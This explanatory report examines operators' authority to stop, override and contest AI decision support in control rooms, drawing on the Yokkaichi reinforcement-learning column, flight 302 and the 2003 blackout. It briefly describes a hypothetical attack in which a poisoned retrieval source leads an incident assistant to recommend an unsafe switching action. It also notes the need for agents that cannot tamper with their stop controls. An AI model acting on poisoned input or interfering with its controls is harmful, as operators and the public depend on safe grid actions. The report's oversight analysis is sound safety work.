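# Interrupt authority and contestability: conditions for safe AI decision support in critical infrastructure

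## What does AI decision support do in a control room, and what does it mean to interrupt or contest it?

AI decision support is software that predicts, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject the action. In critical infrastructure, that person is usually an operator on shift in a control room. Critical infrastructure means the power, water, transport and communications systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or essential services. Control rooms have long relied on forecasts and automatic controllers. The newer systems learn from data, and some propose particular actions as well as making forecasts. A few carry out those actions.

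The operator is the usual safeguard against a bad output. To fill that role, the operator needs interrupt authority, which is the permission and practical ability to halt, reject or reverse what the system does in time to make a difference. The operator also needs grounds for interrupting, which come from explanations that can be checked and disputed during the work.

### The layers under the operator's desk

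Most machinery in a plant or a grid runs automatically. The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology. A sensor measures something physical, such as a pressure or a voltage. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor) makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers often connect loops so that one supplies the set point for another.

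The control system sits above the loops. On a single site, such as a refinery or a water treatment works, it is usually a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer sends set points to local controllers. Grids, pipelines and railways are too spread out for a DCS, so they use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a central server polls remote sites, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and sends commands back. Operators use the same screens to see the state of the process, its history and its alarms, and to change set points and controller settings.

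A safety instrumented system provides independent protection. It consists of sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance. A safe state is a condition in which the process can stay without causing harm. Designers traditionally kept the system physically separate so that a fault in the ordinary control system could not disable it, though some newer products let the two communicate. On a power grid, protective relays do a similar job, and their local programming lets them act without waiting for the control centre.

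Protection of this kind responds only to conditions that someone foresaw and set a threshold for. A recommendation that slowly wears out a pump or leaves the grid one fault away from an overload will not cause a trip if every reading stays within limits. The operator handles these conditions between normal running and a trip, and much decision support is meant for the same conditions.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, maps the levels at which AI can be used. Small predictive models can run inside local controllers and flag anomalies. Others read SCADA or DCS data for early signs of equipment trouble, and at site level they forecast maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators. Language models typically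 sit further up, in the business network, and sometimes work on data exported from the plant. Treating all of these as one "AI layer" is a simplification, but a useful one, because most decision support reads from the control system and puts advice on a screen. The important question about any given product is whether it can also write to the control system.

Control room work is still surprisingly manual. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a joint workshop with European grid, rail and air traffic organisations, reports that grid engineers with an overloaded line have little access to automated assistants. They think of a remedy, such as reconnecting part of the network or shifting generation from one plant to another, and test it in a simulator. Air traffic supervisors who split and merge sectors of airspace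 work from information scattered across several platforms.

### From advice to control

AI systems differ in how directly their output affects the physical process. Predictions affect it least directly because they propose no action. Larson (2026) reports in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* that Santee Cooper, a power utility in South Carolina, puts the savings from its AI forecasting at up to $100,000 an hour. People who plan from a forecast will still carry its errors into their plans.

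Ranked recommendations are a step closer to direct control of the equipment. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, GridOptions, as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Systems that prepare one specific action and wait for approval are closer still, and in closed-loop control the output goes straight to the equipment. A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, has operated under both of these last two arrangements.

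The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Its liquid level has to stay steady or product quality falls. It should also use as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Two standard kinds of automation had failed to manage this: PID controllers, which correct an error according to its size, persistence and rate of change, and advanced process control, in which a mathematical model feeds set points to PID controllers. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, as Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company that now owns the plant, says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

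The control-system maker Yokogawa and the plant's then owner, JSR, gave control of the valves to a reinforcement-learning program, one that learns by trial and reward which actions lead to good results. According to Yokogawa (2022), the program first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred. When they checked it against live data, they also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. By Sakura's account, the approval stage lasted six months, during which operators reviewed each recommended valve setting and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The engineers closed the loop only after this stage, letting the program set the valves directly. It ran the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (35 days, or 840 hours) while people monitored it, and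 all the product met its specification.

Sakura said the AI model was never the only safety barrier. Rule-based limits constrained the program's output, the existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could stop the program and return to ordinary DCS operation.

ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, formally adopted the system after it had run for almost another year. Yokogawa (2023) reported that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control; this figure does not cover the plant's total steam use. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years, without model-related problems according to Sakura. These accounts all come from the vendor, its customer or coverage that the vendor sponsored, and they differ in places. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown. According to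 Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version started after a shutdown in April 2022, though these may have been different shutdowns. Even so, four years of routine production is good evidence that a learned controller can handle a narrow task that engineers can simulate well, but much weaker evidence that one could handle a task such as running a transmission grid in a storm.

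During the six months of review, the valves stayed where they were unless an operator approved a change, but in closed loop the program could move them even if the operator did nothing. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats this difference as the crucial line between a "human in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision, and a "human on the loop", who supervises and can step in. It also describes automation with no human in the loop, which suits tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds, and a "human in command", who sets goals and limits for the AI during a crisis.

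| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What interrupting consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No action follows directly | Disregarding the forecast and revising any plan made from it |
| Ranked recommendations | No action follows | Choosing another option, or none |
| Action awaiting approval | The action does not happen | Refusing approval |
| Closed-loop control | The system goes on acting | Stopping the system and running the process another way |

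Doing nothing can be unsafe in the first three rows, since an overloaded line keeps heating while the operator thinks. The boundaries between rows are also not strict. For example, Yokogawa also describes a milder kind of automation in which the AI enters only set points and conventional controllers still move the valves.

### What is running in late 2026

Much of the AI that power utilities use is for forecasting and maintenance. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to service first. Uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit were limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Some uses are closer to running the power system. Larson reports that NextEra, a large US power company,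 attributes $20 million in savings to AI that optimises dispatch, the choice of which plants generate and how much. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of risk in a "growing dependency".

Closed-loop control by learned systems has spread beyond Yokkaichi. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) put several coordinated agents in direct control of the unit that removes acid gases. The agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not chatbots. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way when the company announced the project in October 2025.

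Much of the AI use on the grid that the trade press reports is for planning. The US grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. The Texas operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same purpose, according to Walton (2026) in *Machine Learning Curves*. Mistakes in a connection study can do real damage, but engineers have time to find them before anything is built. PJM was still exploring how to use AI in running a regional grid more broadly. Its strategy chief, Khan (2026), described a first annual meeting on the subject that October in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*.

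Language-model agents for grid studies are now being tested. Picault and Goubet, who work at RTE, the French transmission operator, have connected language models to one of its grid simulators (*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, 2026). An engineer asks, for instance, which limits the network would breach if a certain line failed. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, the engineer approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations and summarise the results. In early tests, an agent completed such an analysis on standard benchmark networks and on grids of realistic size. Picault and Goubet have not yet reported measured success rates. They say that, among other problems to solve before operational use, the agents must become reliable over long tasks and produce summaries that engineers can trace to the underlying data.

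Other projects are at an even earlier stage. The US Energy Department is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for power systems and other critical fields and describes them as "increasingly proposed". CISA and ASD's ACSC say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants and networks of this kind.

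### Interrupting and contesting

Interrupting an AI agent can mean pausing it, redirecting it, stopping it or reversing what it has done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that people must be able to do all four at any point. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the controls. Reversal is important in a physical plant because halting the software does not undo its last command, so a valve may stay open and a tank may go on filling.

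Those are properties of the machine and its surroundings, but authority also requires permission, which engineering cannot supply. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, frames this as a set of questions about who may interrupt a system, on what triggers and in what sequence, who may challenge the decision, and who is liable for a wrongful stop. A utility can leave all of these unanswered and still have a person formally in charge. This report uses "nominal oversight" to mean that the person in charge cannot in practice change the outcome. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and infrastructure security, warns that nominal authority may not give effective control during an incident.

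Whether an interruption comes in time depends partly on what Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and shifting generation takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to read the AI's advice, doubt it, check it and choose something else.

Contestability entered debates about automated decisions as a right of the people affected by them, such as an applicant who is refused a loan and wants a human to review the case. For operators, contesting still means challenging a decision, but they work for the organisation that runs the system. They also have to raise the challenge before the action takes effect or soon after, whereas a loan applicant can take weeks to challenge a decision already made.

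*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) gives a definition close to this use, in which authorised personnel can reject or override an output without disrupting the workflow. That is a minimum, and on its own it hardly differs from an override. A contestable explanation also lets the operator check, dispute and change the premises behind a recommendation, and those changes affect the recommendation. An operator who knows that a pump is out of service should be able to correct the system's premise that it is available and see whether the advice changes.

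The 35 days at Yokkaichi show why interrupting a program and contesting it depend on each other. The operators could stop the program, but in Yokogawa's customer story a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators during the run, asking whether it was all right to do so. The program was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and from the movements alone they could hardly tell a mistake from a better method than their own. A stop control is of little use to operators who can't tell the difference. The product met its specification, so the program was presumably right. But suppose a clear explanation had shown one of them that it was relying on a faulty level sensor. If that operator still felt bound to ask permission, they would have understood the error but left the program running while they waited for an answer.

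## When does an operator have real authority over an AI system, and when only in name?

An operator who understands a fault but has to wait for permission to act has only part of the authority the job requires. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define oversight as effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions, all of which are needed to reduce risk reliably: causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (the overseer knows which action it is), self-control (the overseer can carry it through) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to).

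### Four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which seem to influence the system but don't, such as a broken stop button. In a control room, for example, a "reject" button might clear a recommended set point from the screen after the AI system has already sent it to the controller. The operator would press the button and the pump would keep speeding up. An unattractive option can still be a real one. A person who can halt a whole production line has causal power, even though halting it is expensive.

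Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do to make a decision. An operator can know enough to reject a neural network's forecast without knowing how the network computes it, if the screen shows that the forecast assumes power from a generator that is shut for repairs. The condition fails if the operator approves a recommended switching plan for a network that changed ten minutes ago because the screen doesn't show the age of the measurements behind the plan.

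Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A night-shift operator at a water works where the AI system has run correctly for months may miss the first minutes of a fault, even with a clear display and a working stop control.

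Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight. An overseer can lack them without any malice. For example, an operator who uses the AI system to raise throughput, and whose bonus depends on throughput, has a reason to approve its recommendations without much scrutiny. The design of the job affects motivation too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) reports a study in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A control room operator who must approve hundreds of recommendations a shift faces a similar task, although running a refinery is very different from marking exams.

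Sterz and colleagues deliberately use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. They leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. A utility can therefore use the four conditions to find out which one is missing, but not to decide whether its oversight is effective enough.

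### Able to act, and able to act now

Permission has no obvious place among the four conditions. An operator whose manager forbids overrides can still physically press the button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier work and adds permission. It sets out two preconditions for intervention. Oversight capability is whether the overseer is able to act, and it covers permission, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. Intervention feasibility is whether the action is available and viable in the current circumstances, given the effort and money it takes, its urgency, the policies that govern it, and the harm it might do.

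Suppose an operator has the training and written permission to disconnect an AI system that dispatches power plants. Dispatching by hand takes four people, but only two are on shift at the evening peak. The operator has the capability to intervene, but intervention isn't feasible until more staff arrive. Managers can check capability from certificates and job descriptions, but feasibility changes from hour to hour. An audit on a quiet morning may therefore find that the operator has authority they would lack during a storm.

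Gaube and colleagues also applied their framework to several cases on paper. In a hiring case, they found that naming two official overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

According to the review *SoK*, newer AI systems widen this gap between nominal and effective control because they are opaque, produce persuasive outputs and can act faster than people can check. In its hypothetical example, a transmission company uses an AI assistant during incidents, and an attacker corrupts one of the sources from which the assistant retrieves information. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, short of time and tired of alarms, may accept it because it appears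 to follow procedure, despite having formal authority to refuse. *SoK* concludes that operators need "actionable authority" to interpret a recommendation, override it or fall back safely. General principles of human oversight often leave out the procedures for this, such as how to escalate a decision or switch to a fallback. The review does not measure how often control fails in practice.

### Twelve assumptions

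Organisations can unintentionally end up with oversight in name only because they make false assumptions about machines and people. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), lists twelve such assumptions.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | Real surroundings change, and signs and sensors get damaged |
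| The system will hand over control in unusual cases | It may not recognise its own limits, or may have no means of handing over |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Suggestions frame the choice, and people defer to them (automation bias) |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Accepting an output because a machine produced it amounts to automation |
| Operators have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences, or feel unqualified to disagree |
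| People and machines work better together | The combination can join the weaknesses of both |
| Operators have suitable means to override | Controls may be slow or confusing, and the design may favour automation |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | They can create false confidence and often miss unusual cases |
| Oversight makes up for the system's defects | Errors can be subtle, and relying on people can discourage testing |
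| Operators know what to do | Many organisations give no clear protocol for intervening |
| Operators are able to do it | People take over badly when an emergency interrupts long monitoring |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Targets and incentives can pull them another way |

The paper's example of missing means to override is also its clearest case of nominal authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially override it, and the override function worked, but the organisation kept them from using it in practice. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

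Most of the examples in the European Union paper concern decisions about people, such as welfare, policing and exam grades, and they illustrate the assumptions without showing how common they are. A wrongly classified job seeker may never come to anyone's notice, whereas control-room operators get feedback from the physical process, such as a level gauge reading when a tank is overfilling. However, they have less time to respond. Two well-documented accidents show the harm the assumptions do under those conditions. In the first, a flight-control function responded to a sensor reading according to fixed rules, and in the second, ordinary alarm software stopped working, so neither involved AI in today's sense.

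### Flight 302: the stop worked, the reversal did not

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser, to "trim" the aircraft so that it flies steadily without constant force on the control column. They normally use an electric switch, and the backup is a wheel that they turn by hand.

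*Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page from France's air accident bureau (BEA), includes the official Ethiopian summary and the French investigators' comments. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor began to give false readings. MCAS first ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser a long way towards nose-down. The captain pulled back with a force of over 90 pounds (about 400 newtons) but used the electric trim only briefly. When MCAS activated again, he used the trim for nine seconds, which cancelled the second movement but left most of the first in place.

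The crew then followed Boeing's procedure and cut the power to the stabiliser motor. The cockpit transcript in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* puts this at 05:40:37, about 15 seconds after the second activation began. The switches worked, and when MCAS issued another nose-down command six seconds later, the stabiliser did not move.

But the same switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so they could reverse MCAS's trim changes only with the hand wheel. The first officer tried it and said, "It is not working." According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft was then 2.5 units out of trim and flying at 340 knots. Air loads on the stabiliser make the wheel harder to turn as speed rises. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators found the wheel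 "not movable" above 220 knots at that degree of mis-trim. The crew eventually switched the motor back on. MCAS activated once more and the aircraft went into its final dive.

Causal power was the condition that most clearly failed. The pilots could stop the automation but could not reverse its effects, and stopping it also disabled the electric trim, the better tool for reversing them. Investigators disagree about how much of the outcome the crew could have changed. According to AIN (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that enough nose-up electric trim would have kept the control forces manageable throughout the flight, even after the cut-out. France's BEA accepts the Ethiopian findings on what MCAS contributed, but adds that the crew left the engines at take-off thrust and let the speed become excessive, which made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable.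 Both agencies objected that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's performance, and the NTSB (2023) published further comments after the final report appeared.

If the American and French investigators are right, the crew could have recovered by trimming first, then cutting the power, and keeping the speed down. To do this, they had to know that the order and the speed mattered. The airline used only an electronic document system to send crews the information about MCAS issued after an earlier 737 MAX crash, and the BEA says this gave the airline no way to make sure that crews had read and understood it. So epistemic access was also weak, which made the loss of causal power more likely. The European Union paper says of the two 737 MAX crashes that pilots "hesitated or struggled" to override the automation. The crew of flight 302 did struggle, but they hardly hesitated, since they cut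 the power within seconds.

### The 2003 blackout: a working control that nobody used

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and Ontario, in an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure's start to the control room of the utility FirstEnergy.

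Shortly after 14:14 the utility's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. It gave no sign of having failed, and the system had no alarm for such a failure. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which then failed too. Technicians received automatic pages and restarted the main server. At 15:08 their diagnostics indicated that all was well, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and the technicians did not check with the operators.

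For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, despite evidence of trouble from outside the control room. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant phoned repeatedly about voltage spikes. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines failed, each after touching an overgrown tree, and the power they had carried overloaded the remaining lines. It was 15:42 before an operator told the technicians that nothing seemed to be updating. Around 15:45, the shift supervisor told his manager that they appeared to be losing the system.

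Operators could still have relieved the overloaded grid by shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:05:57, when a fourth major line tripped, could have averted the blackout. The supervisor's call came about 20 minutes before that line tripped. FirstEnergy did not attempt to shed load and never formally declared an emergency.

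The main failure was that the operators lacked the one signal that would have prompted them to look, even though most of the control system was still collecting valid data and could send commands. Poor coordination made this worse. Two operators with related duties sat across a hall from each other and kept separate handwritten logs. FirstEnergy had given its staff no simulator training or other formal preparation for emergencies, so even a clear warning would have reached people who had never practised the response.

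Better information might not have been enough, however. FirstEnergy had few breakers that it could open remotely to cut off customers. Its plans assumed a power shortage, in which staff drive out to switch groups of customers off in rotation, but the lines were overloading by the minute and left little time for that. A full restart later fixed the alarm system, but by the time anyone knew it was needed, it had become too risky. Technicians discussed it with the control room after 15:42, and they decided against it because it would have left the operators with even less information during an emergency.

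NERC sets reliability rules for the North American grid. Its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. Somebody had decided how to monitor the alarms, how to train the operators and how many breakers to fit with remote control, and the people on shift that afternoon had to work with the results.

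### Permission, protection and blame

FirstEnergy's written procedures told operators to cut off customers when lines became severely overloaded, so they had the authority on paper. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought operators might hold back even when they knew the danger, because they could face lawsuits or retaliation. It recommended that legislators and regulators protect anyone who cuts off customers under approved guidelines and state publicly that doing so is not a sign of operator failure.

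Shedding 1,500 megawatts would have cut off about one fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout eventually interrupted, but an operator still had reason to hesitate. If it had worked, customers in Cleveland would have been angry about losing power, and there would have been no blackout to compare it with. Operators who override an AI recommendation face the same problem, because the drawbacks of the override are visible at once while the accident it prevented can only be estimated. The European Union paper notes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will later prove correct. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may also let a bad output stand if they doubt that they can justify their objection.

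North American grid rules now address part of this. NERC's standards make the transmission company responsible for keeping its area reliable, by acting itself or instructing others, and for having manual load-shedding plans that staff can carry out in time. An older standard, since retired, required companies to give operating personnel the responsibility and authority to take real-time action. Whether an operator may shed load before phoning a manager therefore depends largely on the company's own procedures. After the blackout, NERC also made FirstEnergy build the capability to cut 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order from the regional coordinator or FirstEnergy's own system operator. With that capability, the 20 minutes after the supervisor's call would have been enough time to cut the load.

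Other hazardous industries give stop-work authority directly to workers. US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to grant everyone on a facility the authority to stop work or refuse a task when they see an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work can restart only after a designated person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger has passed. This split suits AI decision support well because it lets the most junior operator stop the system on a suspicion and leaves the harder judgement of whether to trust it again to someone with time to investigate.

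The comparison is limited because work usually waits when a crew stops lifting a load or welding a pipe, but a grid or a chemical column keeps running after the AI system has stopped, and somebody has to run it. An operator's authority to stop the system therefore depends on a workable fallback. Stops can also cause harm. Shedding load can cut power to people who depend on medical equipment, and Gaube and colleagues note that human intervention can introduce new errors. Unlimited protection for every stop would be hard to defend. Protecting stops made under agreed guidelines, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force proposed, is more reasonable, but the utility must then write guidelines that cover doubtful AI recommendations as well as overloaded lines. Otherwise, an operator who stops the system for a reason nobody foresaw would have no protection in the kind of case where the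 utility most needs a human.

Without such protection, the operator can end up mainly as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist quoted in the European Union paper, calls this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

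The four conditions help show when such blame is unfair. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A person who lacked one of them was not responsible in that sense, even if the job description said otherwise. In both accidents, the operators lacked some control but could still have acted differently. FirstEnergy's alarms never sounded, but its staff could have followed up the calls from their neighbours. On flight 302 the pilots could not turn the trim wheel at 340 knots, though according to the French and American investigators they had better options a minute or two earlier. A fair inquiry examines what the operator could see and do at each moment, and who designed the situation that limited those options.

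### Questions for a control room

A manager's account of who is in charge will usually describe the formal arrangement. These questions get closer to the real one, especially if the people on shift answer them too:

1. When the operator stops the AI system, what does the equipment do next, and can the operator still undo the system's last action?
2. How would the operator find out that the system, or the alarms that watch it, had failed without any sign?
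3. May the person on shift stop the system before calling anyone, and where is that written down?
4. Is the answer the same at three in the morning, with the smallest crew and the most expensive process running?
5. When did an operator last override the system, and did the override change what happened?
6. What happened to the last person who stopped it and turned out to be wrong?

If nobody can remember an operator overriding the system, the system may be very good or the operators may have given up disagreeing with it. The utility will need a test to find out which is true.

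## What must an override consist of to work in time?

Boeing's procedure gave the pilots of flight 302 only one lasting way to stop MCAS, and using it also disabled their electric trim. Control-room operators need more options. Overrides can range from refusing one recommendation to cutting the AI system off from the plant. The table lists six kinds, from mildest to most forceful.

| Override | What it stops | What keeps running | What it can break |
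|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | One proposed action | The AI system, including later advice based on the same error | A plan whose other steps assume the rejected one |
| Hold | New commands | Equipment at its last settings, and any command already under way | A process that needs constant adjustment |
| Restrict to advice | The AI system's direct control of equipment | Its forecasts and recommendations | The operator's workload, since each action now needs a person |
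| Revert to a fallback | The AI system's influence on the process | Conventional automation | Efficiency, and also safety if the fallback uses the same faulty data |
| Take manual control | Automatic control of that process | Independent protection and the rest of the plant | The operator's attention to everything else |
| Disconnect | All traffic between the AI system and the plant | Whatever does not rely on the AI system | Other functions that use its output, and a quick return to service |

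Suppose an AI system at a waterworks either recommends or sets the speed of the pumps that fill a reservoir. The level sensor sticks at a low reading, and the pumps keep running although the reservoir is nearly full. If the system only recommends speeds, the operator can reject the next recommendation, but the stuck sensor will produce much the same one a few minutes later. If the system sets the speeds, an override that holds the current speed is useless because the pumps will keep filling the reservoir.

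Restricting the system to advice would let the operator slow the pumps and still see the forecasts, but it would also add work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that Google's data-centre operators at first carried out an AI system's cooling recommendations by hand. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. A utility that switches from direct control back to advice during an incident returns that work to its operators at a bad time.

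A simple fallback for the reservoir would be float switches that start and stop the pumps at fixed levels. They would solve the problem within seconds, provided they do not depend on the stuck sensor. Manual control would work too, but it would occupy an operator and require skills that staff may have lost. Disconnecting the system has wider effects. The operator might find, for instance, that chlorine dosing relied on the system's flow forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on them, which would reveal such a link beforehand.

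An override's force is therefore a poor guide to its safety. The two mildest do nothing about the rising water, and the most forceful disturbs a part of the works that had no fault. Operators need to be able to use the override that fits the situation without working through the milder ones first.

### Limited interventions and emergency stops

If the only override is a complete shutdown, operators may hesitate to use it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention, which changes an automated system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case. During an intervention, the system stays active in the background, ready to take over again. After an emergency stop, someone has to restart the system, which can be slow and awkward. Herrmann argues that when stopping causes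 such difficulties, people avoid it and either let the process run or find an unofficial way around it.

Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in trucks. Cars joining a motorway sometimes pull in close in front of a truck, and the assistant brakes when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch it off where this happens and forget to switch it back on, which leaves them without its protection against rear-end collisions. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time. The assistant then switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

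Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. At the first level, the user pauses the system or rejects its output, and at the second, the user takes control or corrects the result. At the third, the user temporarily changes the data, thresholds or rules that the system uses, as when an operator marks a pump as unavailable for the night. At the fourth, the user makes such a change as an experiment and watches what happens. The fifth affects how the system will behave in some future period, and the sixth involves several connected processes, whose side effects the user has to foresee. An operator with a few minutes to act will probably manage only the first two or three.

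The controls should also be as quick to reach as an emergency stop, and everyone affected should be able to see when an intervention begins, when it ends and who is in control. Users should be able to undo an intervention's effects. The system should record each intervention and the reason for it, because an operator who makes the same correction every night has found a fault that engineers should fix permanently.

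Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them. He also notes that nobody has built a complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to study. His argument about costly stops is plausible and a good reason to give operators something between shutting the system down and doing nothing.

Automatic resumption needs more caution in a control room than in the truck, where the assistant works correctly and only the traffic is unusual. If an operator suspends an AI system because its sensor data look wrong, the data may still be wrong when the timer runs out. Herrmann would also allow the system to end an intervention that might lead to danger, but this could defeat the override if the operator intervened because the system misjudges danger. Timed resumption is reasonable for unusual conditions outside the AI system, but if the operator suspects the system itself, a person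 should decide when it resumes.

### The time condition

An override has to take effect before the harm does. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a bad output and the point where harm can no longer be avoided. Everything the operator has to do, and the time the equipment needs to react, must fit within it:

*time to notice + time to check + time to decide + time to act + time for the process to respond < time budget*

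In a hypothetical case, a transmission line becomes overloaded and may stay overloaded for at most 15 minutes. An AI system recommends a switching action that would not relieve the overload. The table shows the minutes since the overload began, first if the advice arrives immediately and then if it arrives five minutes late.

| Step | Minutes needed | Finished at, if advice is prompt | Finished at, if advice is 5 minutes late |
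|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the advice looks wrong | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Check it in a simulator | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Decide on another remedy | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Instruct power plants to change their output | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Wait for the flow on the line to fall | 2 | 12 | 17 |

With prompt advice, the line is back within its limit after 12 minutes, three minutes before the deadline. Late advice leaves only 10 minutes for the same 12 minutes of work. The operator finishes giving instructions just as the 15 minutes run out, and the flow falls back within the limit two minutes too late. The operator has the same permission, training and controls in both cases, but the delay reduces the operator's authority to nominal oversight.

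The "last time to decide" that Mussi and colleagues describe leads to the same conclusion. Acting and waiting for the response together take five minutes, so the operator must decide by minute 10. When the advice is late, the operator decides at minute 12, which is two minutes too late.

A five-minute delay is quite possible in a system that works in cycles. The cooling system that Gamble and Gao describe takes a snapshot of its sensors every five minutes. That interval is fine for cooling a building, but a five-minute wait would use up a third of the time available for this line. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that cloud connections can delay data and that AI systems may not meet a plant's timing requirements.

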